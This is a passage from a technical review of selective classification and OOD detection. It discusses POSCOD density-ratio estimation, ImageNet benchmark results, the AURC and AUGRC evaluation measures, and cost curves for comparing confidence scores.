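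The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for all distributions. A method such as MSP could still work well on the OOD inputs that a particular system receives, and the theorem doesn't apply once the developer has unlabelled inputs from deployment or can make assumptions about the distributions.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. Their results do not cover the rejection of ID errors. Assuming only that ID and OOD inputs never overlap is not enough, even with no limit on how many examples the algorithm can take before stopping. But if a known minimum distance separates the two regions, a simple solution is to accept every input within that distance of some training example. No such input can be OOD, and the accepted region grows to cover the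 ID inputs as examples accumulate. If the ID region is also bounded in size, a single limit on the number of examples needed holds for every distribution. Similar results hold for regions that do not overlap when either the ID or the OOD density is smooth enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri also asked whether knowing the OOD share in advance changes what an algorithm can learn. It can, but only when no rule separates ID and OOD inputs perfectly. The same is true of α, because a rule that makes no mistakes of either kind is optimal for every weight. The share matters when a developer has to accept more of one kind of mistake to reduce the other, as is usual with photographs of unknown classes that resemble known ones.

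### Estimating the density ratio and the share

Unlabelled inputs from deployment can supply the missing information. Franc and colleagues suggest simply recording what the classifier receives. Their method, POSCOD (Plugin estimate of the Optimal SCOD strategy), uses these recordings together with the labelled ID data. It trains a second classifier to tell which of the two samples an input came from. If the samples are equally large and a fraction π of the recordings are OOD, the odds that an input x came from the recordings are

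odds(x) = πg(x) + (1 − π)

For example, if π = 0.2, a photograph of a kind that never occurs among OOD inputs has a density ratio of zero and odds of 0.8. A photograph with odds of 1.8 has a density ratio of (1.8 − 0.8)/0.2 = 5. Subtracting the lowest odds from 1 gives the OOD share, which we can then use to convert all other odds into density ratios.

An ordinary binary classifier ends in a sigmoid function, whose odds can fall all the way to zero. This would be right only if every recording were OOD. POSCOD uses a "corrected sigmoid", which gives the probability that an input came from the ID sample as

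1 / (1 + a + exp(z))

where z is a weighted sum of the image's features plus a constant. The odds are then a + exp(z), so they can never fall below a. Training finds the feature weights and a together. With samples of equal size, the estimated OOD share is 1 − a, and for other sizes the formula has a known correction. The model is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance, although Franc and colleagues do not require this. The rule then adds the estimated density ratio, weighted by αT/(1 − α), to 1 − MSP, and the developer sets the threshold on ID data.

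The loss-based rule of Narasimhan and colleagues learns from the same two kinds of data. According to Franc and colleagues, it uses the ordinary sigmoid, which does not provide the share π of OOD inputs in the mixture. The developer has to obtain this share separately before converting the odds into density ratios. One way would be to collect inputs that certainly do not resemble any OOD input. Their average odds should be close to 1 − π when the two samples are the same size.

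Another approach needs only a confidence score. *Best-bin estimation*, which *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies to a different problem, compares how often the score exceeds a threshold in a pure sample (here, ID inputs) and in a mixture (deployment inputs). If 40% of ID inputs and 34% of deployment inputs score above some threshold, the ratio is 0.85. If no OOD input scores that high, 0.85 is the ID share and π is 0.15. Any OOD inputs above the threshold would raise the ratio, so the method uses the threshold with the lowest ratio. If every threshold has some OOD inputs above it, the estimate of π is too low.

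*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) starts from two unlabelled mixtures with different proportions. A developer could use recordings from two periods as the mixtures. The unknown proportions determine how to combine the mixtures to recover each pure distribution. If the ID shares were 0.9 and 0.6, the ID distribution would be 1.33 times the first mixture minus 0.33 times the second. If they were 0.9 and 0.85, the weights would be 3 and −2, so random differences between the recordings would have a much larger effect. Neither of these 2026 papers deals with OOD inputs in deployment, where π can change while the developer is still collecting the sample.

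All of these methods can fail. POSCOD requires that the OOD distribution not be a mixture that includes the ID distribution. Suppose 20% of recorded inputs are OOD, but a quarter of those look exactly like a random sample of pet photographs. The recordings would then be indistinguishable from a stream with 15% OOD inputs, and the estimate would be too low however much data was collected. The opposite error occurs if ID inputs change after training, for instance because users have a new camera. The second classifier can then recognise recorded pets by the camera and count them as OOD.

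A low OOD share makes the problem harder. At π = 0.01, the odds are 1.04 for a photograph with a density ratio of 5 and 0.99 for one with a density ratio of zero, and the second classifier has to detect this small difference. POSCOD also divides by the estimated share, so if the odds are right but the estimated share is half the true share, the differences between the estimated density ratios are twice as large as they should be.

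Minimising expected cost would avoid part of this problem. If the recordings have the same mix as future inputs and the samples are equally large, the term wg in the optimal rule equals

[c/(1 − c)] × [odds(x)/(1 − π) − 1]

This expression divides by 1 − π instead of π. If the developer took the share to be 4% when it was really 2%, the scale of the density ratios would halve, but 1/(1 − π) would change by only 2%. The developer would still need accurate odds, but leaving π out of the objective makes the rule more sensitive to errors in estimating π.

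### Results on ImageNet

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on five OOD datasets, using a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two of the datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, are hard to distinguish from the known classes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories. NINCO contains 5,879 images checked by hand, including some of marbled newts (the common newt is a known class). The other three datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and Openimage-O.

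Their measure, AuSRT, is the area under the curve of the share-free objective against the ID acceptance rate. For a single confidence score, it is simply a weighted average of two older measures:

AuSRT = (1 − α) × (AURC on ID inputs) + α × (1 − AUROC for OOD detection)

The second term follows because the area under the curve of o against the ID acceptance rate is 1 − AUROC. For MSP on SSB-hard, the ID AURC is 6.95% and the AUROC is 72.09%, so AuSRT at α = 0.5 is (6.95 + 27.91)/2 = 17.43%. This matches the detailed results, though the main table has 17.47%. AuSRT also keeps α fixed while T varies, so the implied costs change along the curve. With α = 0.5 and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, an accepted OOD input costs as much as an ID error at T = 1, but only a tenth as much at T = 0.1.

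The results below are in per cent, with α = 0.5 and an unlabelled mixture that is half OOD. "Linear" is the weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Openimage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC (MSP, Gradnorm) | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
| Density ratio alone, corrected sigmoid | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
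| SIRC, corrected sigmoid | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Linear, corrected sigmoid (POSCOD) | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| SIRC, ordinary sigmoid | 11.27 | 9.28 | 4.34 | 5.94 | 7.22 |
| Linear, ordinary sigmoid | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |

POSCOD has by far the lowest AuSRT on SSB-hard and the lowest on all five datasets. Neither of its components does nearly as well alone, which supports the theory that a good rule needs both. But the first two rows use no OOD images, whereas the density ratio comes from a mixture that contains images from the same OOD dataset as the test images, though not the test images themselves. Much of the advantage over MSP therefore comes from knowing what kind of OOD input to expect. Recordings from deployment would provide this knowledge only as long as the same kinds of OOD input keep arriving.

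The comparison with SIRC is fairer when both rules use the same density ratio, but the result depends on how the developer estimates that ratio. SIRC does much better with the ordinary sigmoid than with the corrected one. With the ordinary sigmoid, SIRC scores 4.34 on iNaturalist, which is close to POSCOD's 4.16 and better than the linear rule's 5.15 with the same sigmoid.

SIRC's default constants also account for part of the gap. Franc and colleagues estimated a better density ratio from labelled OOD images, which a developer would not normally have. With that ratio and default settings, SIRC scored 13.24 on SSB-hard and the linear rule scored 6.10 (lower is better). When they tuned the settings of both on the test data, the scores fell to 6.59 and 5.88. Tuned SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO, at 6.61 against 6.67. But the linear rule kept a clear lead on Textures after tuning, at 4.23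 against 7.45, so the form of the rule mattered more there.

The paper describes POSCOD as consistently better across all ID datasets, but its detailed results include an exception. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, POSCOD scores 8.93, worse than MSP at 6.70 and a nearest-neighbour detector at 5.41. Using the test data to tune only the weight between POSCOD's two scores lowers its result to 5.07. This suggests that the density ratio ranked inputs usefully but was on the wrong scale, as it would be if the estimated share of OOD inputs were wrong. When the OOD data are instead handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, POSCOD scores 0.30 and MSP 3.98.

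### Small shares and small weights

The tests above use a mixture in which half of the inputs are OOD, which is more than most deployed systems are likely to receive. Franc and colleagues also trained POSCOD on mixtures with smaller shares, keeping α at 0.5:

| OOD share in the unlabelled mixture | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Openimage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.20 | 12.41 | 4.54 | 5.52 | 9.11 |
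| 0.2 | 13.91 | 12.68 | 4.36 | 4.98 | 7.68 |
| 0.3 | 10.94 | 10.11 | 4.30 | 4.83 | 7.67 |
| 0.4 | 9.67 | 10.27 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 7.17 |
| 0.5 | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| Best existing single score | 17.43 | 13.50 | 6.95 | 7.03 | 8.85 |

(The published sweep has lower values for a share of 0.5, such as 5.88 on SSB-hard, but these match the results tuned on test data. The table uses the untuned ones.)

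On iNaturalist and Textures, POSCOD works almost as well with an OOD share of 10% as with 50%. At 10%, however, it loses nearly all of its advantage over MSP on SSB-hard and falls behind the best existing score on Openimage-O. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail as the share approaches zero, but they did not test shares below 10%.

Another sweep keeps the mixture at half OOD and varies α. At α = 0.9, POSCOD scores 9.97 on SSB-hard, and SIRC, using the same density ratio, scores 20.13. At α = 0.1, the two are nearly equal on SSB-hard, at 8.44 and 8.43, and SIRC is ahead on NINCO, at 8.10 to POSCOD's 8.32. Plain MSP would score about 8.26 on NINCO by the AuSRT formula. POSCOD still beats SIRC on the other three datasets, but by at most 0.9 percentage points.

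The ranking of existing scores also changes with α. ASH, an OOD detector that modifies the network's internal activations, has an ID AURC of 11.32%, much worse than MSP's 6.95%, but a higher AUROC than MSP on all five OOD datasets. Based on these figures, ASH overtakes MSP at α = 0.34 on iNaturalist, 0.56 on NINCO and 0.85 on SSB-hard.

Small values of α matter for ordinary deployments. With equal costs and an ID acceptance rate of 95%, α = 0.1 corresponds to an OOD share of just under 10%. A developer who recorded inputs from such a deployment would have both a small α and a mixture with few OOD inputs. Either condition alone eliminates most or all of POSCOD's advantage on SSB-hard, and no published sweep tests the two together.

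## Replacing the area under the risk-coverage curve

Most of the comparisons so far rank methods by AURC. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main measure for any method for detecting a classifier's mistakes. Three of the four authors later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argues for replacing AURC with the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk curve. In this section, every accepted wrong label costs 1 unless a value of c is given.

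### Different kinds of failure in one benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues objected that researchers tested confidence scores on only some of the inputs that make classifiers fail. Papers on OOD detection used inputs from new classes, while most other papers used test data from the training distribution. In deployment, inputs can also change while still belonging to a known class. A classifier that separates apes from bears might receive an ape of an unfamiliar breed or a blurred photograph of a bear. A strict OOD detection test might require rejecting both, even if the classifier labels them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues instead count any wrong prediction as a failure, whatever the cause.

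They chose AURC because a confidence method can also change the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an additional module to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a softmax averaged over 50 passes with random parts of the network switched off. But the network behind the averaged softmax was more accurate and had a lower AURC on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100). Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked ConfidNet, which lets more errors through.

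Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, trains classifiers on six image datasets and tests them on ordinary test images, unfamiliar sub-classes, corrupted images and new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax scores across this range. Scores popular in OOD detection did best only when the new classes looked very different from the known ones. On a CIFAR-100 network, for example, the largest logit had a higher AURC than MSP on ordinary test images (0.088 against 0.070) but a lower one when Tiny ImageNet supplied the new classes (0.270 against 0.321).

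For tests with new classes, however, Jaeger and colleagues remove the ID errors so that the result reflects only the new classes. These tests therefore compare OOD inputs with correct ID predictions and do not penalize a score for ranking ID errors badly, so they cannot show the crossovers described in the earlier sections.

### Five requirements and a counterexample

Traub and colleagues list five requirements for a measure that summarises all thresholds:

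- It depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves when either of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It judges the ranking as AUROC does, by how many pairs of correct and wrong predictions are in the wrong order.
- It works with any confidence score, including one that does not come from the classifier's output.
- It works with any error function, such as one that gives rare classes more weight.

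AUROC fails the first requirement because it ignores accuracy. According to Traub and colleagues, AURC and its excess and normalised versions fail the second and third. They demonstrate this with three rankings of twenty predictions. The rankings below are invented but have the same structure. Position 1 is the most confident prediction.

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
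|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| C | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.081 |

A and B have the same accuracy and AUROC, but A's AURC is two and a half times B's. C has lower accuracy and AUROC than A but a much better AURC. The single error at the top of A causes both results, because AURC gives errors more weight the closer they are to the top.

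In a test of N predictions, an error at position t in the ranking adds (1/N)(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. It adds (N − t + ½)/N² to AUGRC, an amount that falls linearly with t. With 10,000 predictions, an error in first place therefore adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking, but twice as much to AUGRC.

Whether B is better than A depends on the coverage. At 50% coverage, one in ten accepted labels is wrong under A and none under B. At 80% coverage, one in sixteen is wrong under A and four in sixteen under B. AURC therefore strongly favors B, even though B makes four times as many errors as A at 80% coverage, which is an ordinary operating point.

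The example is less damaging to AURC than it appears, because the second requirement uses the third's definition of ranking quality. AURC improves when the classifier corrects an error and everything else stays the same, or when an error swaps places with a correct prediction ranked below it. It fails the second requirement only if "the same ranking quality" means the same AUROC, and someone who thinks confident errors are worse than others has no reason to accept that definition.

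### The formula for AUGRC

AUGRC has a simple derivation. Draw one input at random and use its confidence score as the threshold, then draw a second input. AUGRC is the probability that the rule accepts the second input and its label is wrong. This can happen in two ways:

- The first prediction is correct, the second is wrong, and the second scores higher. The probability is acc·(1 − acc)·(1 − AUROC), where acc is the accuracy.
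- Both predictions are wrong and the second scores higher. The probability is ½(1 − acc)², since either of the two is equally likely to score higher.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For ranking A, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.06. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random predictions are both wrong, or that one is wrong and scores higher than the correct one. That probability is twice the value of their formula.)

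A perfect ranking has an AUGRC of ½(1 − acc)² and a random one ½(1 − acc). Rescaling AUGRC between these two values, as relative AURC does for AURC, gives 2(1 − AUROC). For a single classifier, AUGRC and AUROC therefore rank confidence scores in the same order, and reporting both adds no independent evidence. AUGRC is more informative than AUROC only when the classifiers being compared also differ in accuracy.

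Generalised risk is selective risk times coverage, so twice the AUGRC is the average selective risk when the likelihood of each coverage target is proportional to the coverage. Coverages below 10% receive 1% of the weight, compared with 10% in AURC, and those above 70% receive 51%, compared with 30%. Choosing between AURC and AUGRC therefore means choosing between these weightings, and AUGRC's is as much a convention as AURC's uniform one. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to part of the curve when a user knows that some coverages are irrelevant.

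### How often the ranking of methods changed

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on FD-Shifts. For each of the six datasets, they drew 500 random resamples of the ordinary test images, ranked the scores on each resample and averaged the ranks. On five of the six datasets, the top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC. Statistical tests on the resamples indicated that both rankings were stable, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the differences.

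The practical effect is smaller than that count suggests. On the original test sets, without resampling, the same score ranks first under both measures for all six datasets, but the top three differ for three of them. In 20 of the paper's 21 tests, which include tests with shifted images, a score that ranks first by AURC also ranks first by AUGRC, sometimes in a tie.

Some of the changes in ranking also come from training. Traub and colleagues used each measure to choose certain settings on validation data, so the two rankings can involve different networks. On BREEDS, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes, one entropy-based score ranks seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When both measures use the same settings, it ranks first by AURC and second by AUGRC.

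The clearest real example of their objection comes from CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers, which trains a network to produce its own abstention score, had higher accuracy and AUROC than an entropy score averaged over random passes. DeepGamblers ranks eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC, while the entropy score ranks fifth and seventh. In the run the paper examines, DeepGamblers made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones account for its poor AURC. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

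The weights show how so few images can matter. In a test of 10,000 images, an error in tenth place adds about 0.0007 to AURC. Most of the AURCs that Jaeger and colleagues report for this test are between 0.005 and 0.006, so one mislabelled photograph can account for about an eighth of the total. The same error adds 0.0001 to an AUGRC of 0.0044. This is a strong practical reason to use AUGRC when classifiers are accurate and a dataset's labels are imperfect.

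### AUGRC for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs

The formula extends to SCOD when both kinds of wrong acceptance cost the same. Correct predictions make up 1 − q of all inputs, where q = (1 − π)ε + π as before. Let A_E be the AUROC for separating correct predictions from ID errors, and A_O the AUROC for separating them from OOD inputs. Then

AUGRC = (1 − q)[(1 − π)ε(1 − A_E) + π(1 − A_O)] + ½q²

The last term is what remains with a perfect selector. For two scores on the same classifier, everything except A_E and A_O is the same, so the scores have equal AUGRCs when

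π/(1 − π) = ε(A_E of the first − A_E of the second) / (A_O of the second − A_O of the first)

The averages that Xia and Bouganis report for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200 are 0.9041 and 0.9100 for MSP, and 0.8205 and 0.9206 for Energy, with ε = 0.1901. The right side is then 0.1901 × 0.0836/0.0106 = 1.50, which puts the crossover at an OOD share of about 60%. This figure is a calculation from published averages, not an experimental result. The same formula gives the following AUGRCs:

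| OOD share, π | Perfect selector | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0181 | 0.0328 | 0.0457 |
| 0.3 | 0.0938 | 0.1163 | 0.1208 |
| 0.5 | 0.1770 | 0.1990 | 0.2000 |
| 0.8 | 0.3511 | 0.3634 | 0.3625 |

At 95% recall of correct predictions, the same two scores exchange rank at about 30%. The network, the scores and the OOD datasets are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the measure. The quantity 1 − A_O is the fraction of OOD inputs that a score accepts, averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and 1 − A_E is the same average for ID errors. A switch from MSP to Energy has these effects:

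| | Additional ID errors accepted | Additional OOD inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At 95% recall | 17.7 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Average over all recalls | 8.4 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |

Energy's advantage over MSP on OOD inputs is much larger at 95% recall than on average, so at many other thresholds it must be very small or even negative. Its disadvantage on ID errors is also larger at 95% recall, but only about twice the average. Averaging over all thresholds therefore makes Energy look worse than it does at 95% recall, and more of the inputs must be OOD before it overtakes MSP.

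A developer who intends to run the system at 95% recall should use the 30% figure. The 60% figure suits a comparison that assumes no particular threshold, but it is less certain. The crossover would fall to about 50% if Energy's A_O were 0.005 higher, and rise to about 74% if it were 0.005 lower.

AUGRC still depends on the mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs, as the first of the two tables shows. At an OOD share of 50%, almost nine-tenths of MSP's AUGRC is unavoidable for this classifier. AUGRC's emphasis on high coverage also becomes a drawback when OOD inputs are common. At the same 50% share, the coverages at which even a perfect selector must accept inputs the classifier gets wrong carry 60% of the weight in AURC and 84% in AUGRC.

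When costs are unequal, the order of ID errors relative to OOD inputs also matters, so the formula needs a third AUROC that measures how well the two are separated.

### The case for keeping AURC

Someone who sees only accepted predictions needs to know what fraction of them are wrong. Suppose one system accepts 10% of its inputs and mislabels half of them, while another accepts everything and mislabels 5%. Both have a generalised risk of 0.05, but a doctor who reads only the accepted results would find the first system useless. Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose result the system has accepted at a known threshold, but they object to averaging it over thresholds.

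Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC. They evaluate classifiers that label Android apps as harmless or malicious and refer uncertain cases to analysts. They wanted a measure that gives more weight to confident errors, because these never reach an analyst. CADE, one of the detectors they tested, treats apps far from the training data as uncertain, but its errors were concentrated among apps close to that data. This kind of failure places many errors among the most confident predictions, where AURC weights them most.

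Their choice of measure made little difference to the results, since the rankings by excess AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91. The argument also only partly fits their deployment. In their simulation, the target is to refer about 12% of apps each month, so coverage is about 88%. At that threshold, the system accepts an error whether it ranks first or halfway down in confidence, and the harm is the same. Giving confident errors extra weight makes more sense for a system that accepts few inputs, or one whose users act on the confidence score itself.

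Later papers have not settled on either measure. Li and colleagues mention AUGRC but build their own measure on AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both measures for a system that refers uncertain images to radiologists.

*UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models whose errors have different costs, proves that two systems can have the same AURC but different total costs. It also proves that the same problem affects any measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the objection applies to AUGRC too. In the earlier example of twenty photographs, swapping the vehicle in fifth place with the mislabelled pet in eighth leaves AURC and AUGRC unchanged if all errors cost the same. With c = 0.75, the swap lowers AURC from 0.129 to 0.117. Both areas can be computed with a loss that includes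 the costs, which solves the problem.

### Estimates from a finite test set

The emphasis on the top of the ranking also makes AURC harder to estimate. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the AURC of a population of inputs from the value computed on a test set. The weights described earlier are unlimited only for the population. On a test set of n inputs, the usual formula gives an error on the most confident prediction a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.6 for 20 inputs and 9.8 for 10,000.

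They also derive a second estimator, which replaces an input's unknown position in the population with its expected value. If r is the input's position counted from the bottom, the weight is −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)). Both estimators are biased on finite samples but approach the population value as n grows, and the second is always lower. The first and second estimators give 0.077 and 0.075 for ranking B above, and 0.195 and 0.167 for ranking A, which has its error in first place. Papers that use different estimators on small test sets could therefore report different AURCs for the same predictions.

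AUGRC also needs a convention, but the choice matters less. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, connects the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives the weights used above. Using the risk at the right end of each interval instead adds the error rate divided by 2n to AUGRC. This amount is the same for every score on one classifier, but it can change a close comparison between two classifiers with different error rates.

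Tied scores affect both measures. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions get the same score. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic lowered the AURC of MSP from 0.0035 to 0.0010, although the classifier's labels stayed the same. By the formula above, AUGRC would fall from about 0.0018 to 0.0007. Either change is larger than many published differences between methods. Kuboyama handles ties by averaging over every possible order of the tied inputs, as do Herzog and colleagues.

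Comparing confidence scores also takes many labels. To find the more accurate of two classifiers, a developer needs labels only for the inputs on which they disagree. Two confidence scores for the same classifier never disagree about a label, but any error can determine which score has the lower AUGRC because they rank it differently. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the disagreements were always enough to determine which classifier was more accurate, but never enough to determine which had the lower AUGRC. The smallest set of labels that would have determined the lower AUGRC covered 56% to 57% of the test inputs on average. With pre-trained image classifiers and 10,000 test images, finding the best confidence score took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Finding a score with an AUGRC within 0.0005 of the best still took at least half.

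## Cost curves that compare methods over all mixes and cost ratios

AURC and AUGRC each reduce a method to one number, which holds for a single OOD share and a single cost ratio. A cost curve plots expected cost across all shares and ratios, so a reader can see where one method overtakes another and by how much. Drummond and Holte (2005) developed the plot in *Cost Curves* for ordinary binary classifiers. Their horizontal axis covers the proportion of positives rather than the share of OOD inputs, but the same construction works for OOD inputs with few changes.

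Suppose first that both kinds of mistake cost the same. A cost curve then plots the error rate against the fraction of positives in deployment. With no positives, the error rate is the fraction of negatives that the classifier gets wrong, and with only positives, it is the fraction of positives that the classifier gets wrong. At any mix in between, it is a weighted average of the two, so the plot for a classifier with a fixed threshold is a straight line.

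Drummond and Holte's first example compares a decision tree with a rule that tests only one attribute, using a Japanese dataset of credit applications. The two lines cross where 44.5% of applications are positive, with the tree better below that point and the one-attribute rule better above it. The dataset itself has this mix, so error rates measured on it would be tied, even though the two classifiers perform differently at every other mix.

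Unequal costs change what the axes measure but don't move the lines. Drummond and Holte multiply each class's proportion by the cost of misclassifying it, and they divide the expected cost by that of a classifier that gets everything wrong.

### One variable for the mix and the costs

For an abstaining classifier, the two kinds of mistake are accepted ID errors and accepted OOD inputs. The share and the cost combine into

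u = πc / [πc + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

u equals the OOD share when the costs are equal. An OOD share of 25% with c = 0.75 gives u = 0.5, and so does a share of 10% with c = 0.9. The ratio u/(1 − u) is the weight w from the optimal rule, and u is the weight that Narasimhan and colleagues call c_fn.

If the recall of correct predictions is fixed, dividing generalised risk by πc + (1 − π)(1 − c) gives

scaled cost = (1 − u)εe + uo

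The divisor is the cost per input of a system that mislabels every ID input and accepts everything. It is the same for every method, so it does not affect which has the lower cost. The line starts at εe, the accepted errors per ID input, and ends at o, the accepted fraction of OOD inputs.

The acceptance rates that Xia and Bouganis measured on ImageNet-200 supply the endpoints. For the ResNet-50 at 95% recall, averaged over the nine OOD datasets, the scaled costs are:

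| Score | u = 0 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.099 | 0.132 | 0.199 | 0.266 | 0.433 |
| Energy | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.199 | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| SIRC (entropy, Residual) | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.301 |
| SIRC (MSP, Residual) | 0.099 | 0.124 | 0.174 | 0.224 | 0.350 |

Energy's line crosses MSP's at u = 0.297. This one value gives the crossover for every cost ratio, because for any c we can solve the definition of u for π:

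| OOD cost, c | Accepted OOD input relative to an ID error | Energy beats MSP above (generalised risk) | Energy beats MSP above (selective risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 56% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5% | 3.4% |

The last column differs because selective risk divides by coverage, and MSP and Energy accept different numbers of inputs at the same recall. This does not affect the ranking when costs are equal, but it makes a large difference when c = 0.25. Near an OOD share of 83%, the average accepted input already costs about 0.20 under either score, so accepting one more OOD input at 0.25 barely raises the average. MSP accepts many such inputs, and its selective risk rises little as a result. If each cost less than the average, accepting more of them would lower the selective risk. A developer who cares about total harm at a given recall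 should therefore compare generalised risks when the costs are unequal.

### Choosing without knowing u

The easiest step is to discard dominated methods. One method dominates another if its cost is at least as low at every u, and for straight lines, comparing the two endpoints is enough. Of the six scores in the earlier ImageNet comparison, the version of SIRC built on MSP dominates MSP, negative entropy, Energy and ViM. Only the two versions of SIRC remain, and their lines cross at u = 0.069.

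Some of these margins are tiny. At u = 0, the version of SIRC built on MSP beats MSP by less than one accepted error per 10,000 ID images, which is practically a tie. Drummond and Holte recommend plotting the difference between two methods with a confidence interval. In one of their examples, the difference is statistically significant only above 0.7 on the horizontal axis.

Another way to choose is to average the cost over the values of u that seem plausible. Drummond and Holte credit Adams and Hand (1999) with the idea that experts can often give a rough probability distribution over these values. If all values in a range are equally likely, the average cost for a straight line is the cost at the midpoint. Energy has a lower average cost than MSP over the full range from 0 to 1 (0.243 against 0.266), but MSP has the lower average from 0 to 0.2 (0.132 against 0.155). The entropy version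 of SIRC beats both over either range. Adams and Hand objected to averaging over all cost ratios when the user already knows which side of a crossover the true ratio is on, and the same objection applies here.

Averaging scaled costs can also favour a different method than averaging actual costs. Suppose c is 0.75 and the OOD share is equally likely to be 2% or 25%. The corresponding values of u are 0.058 and 0.5. Their average, 0.279, is below the crossover at 0.297, so MSP has the lower average scaled cost. But generalised risk is linear in π, so its average depends on the average share. That share is 13.5%, which is above the 12% crossover, so Energy has the lower average cost in the original units. The two averages disagree because the divisor is 0.26 at the lower share and 0.375 at the higher one, so scaling reduces the influence of the deployment in which mistakes cost more overall.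 A developer who knows c should average generalised risk over π. Scaled cost is useful when only the ratio of the costs is known.

A cautious developer who would rather not state any probabilities can choose the method whose largest regret is smallest. A method's regret at a given u is its cost minus the lowest cost among the candidates at that u. Between MSP and SIRC with entropy, SIRC's largest regret is 0.004, at u = 0, and MSP's is 0.132, at u = 1. The developer would therefore choose SIRC, which has only a slightly higher cost than MSP if OOD inputs turn out to be rare.

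The choice between MSP and Energy depends on the range of u. Over all values of u, MSP's largest regret is 0.079 and Energy's is 0.034, so minimizing the largest regret selects Energy. If u cannot exceed 0.5, MSP's largest regret falls to 0.023 and the same rule selects MSP. For two straight lines, this rule always selects the same method as minimizing the uniform average cost over the same range, because both select the line that is lower at the midpoint. With three or more candidates, the two rules can select different methods, because a method that is always close to the lowest cost but never reaches it can have the smallest worst-case regret without having the lowest average cost.

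All these calculations hold the kind of OOD input fixed. Drummond and Holte note the equivalent limit of their plot, which covers changes in class proportions but not changes within a class. If Energy is a candidate and all OOD inputs are colorectal tissue images, the largest regret of SIRC with entropy is 0.154 rather than 0.004. A developer who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect should draw a separate plot for each plausible kind instead of relying on the average of nine datasets.

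### A cost for losing a correct prediction

Fixing recall keeps the threshold the same at every u. To choose the threshold as well, a developer needs a cost for rejecting a correct prediction. Without that cost, rejecting every input costs nothing, so no other policy can do better.

Let d be this cost, on the same scale as c. For the twenty photographs, with c = 0.75, the total costs of three thresholds are:

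- accepting four photographs costs 6d, because the rule makes no mistakes but loses six correct predictions;
- accepting ten costs 1 + 2d;
- accepting sixteen costs 3, because the rule loses no correct predictions.

Accepting four has the lowest cost when d is below 0.25, the cost of an accepted mislabelled pet. Accepting ten has the lowest cost when d is between 0.25 and 1, and accepting sixteen does when d is above 1. No other threshold has a lower cost than the best of these three at any d.

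Let δ = d/(1 − c), the cost of a lost correct prediction relative to an accepted ID error. The scaled cost becomes

(1 − u)[εe + δ(1 − ε)(1 − a)] + uo

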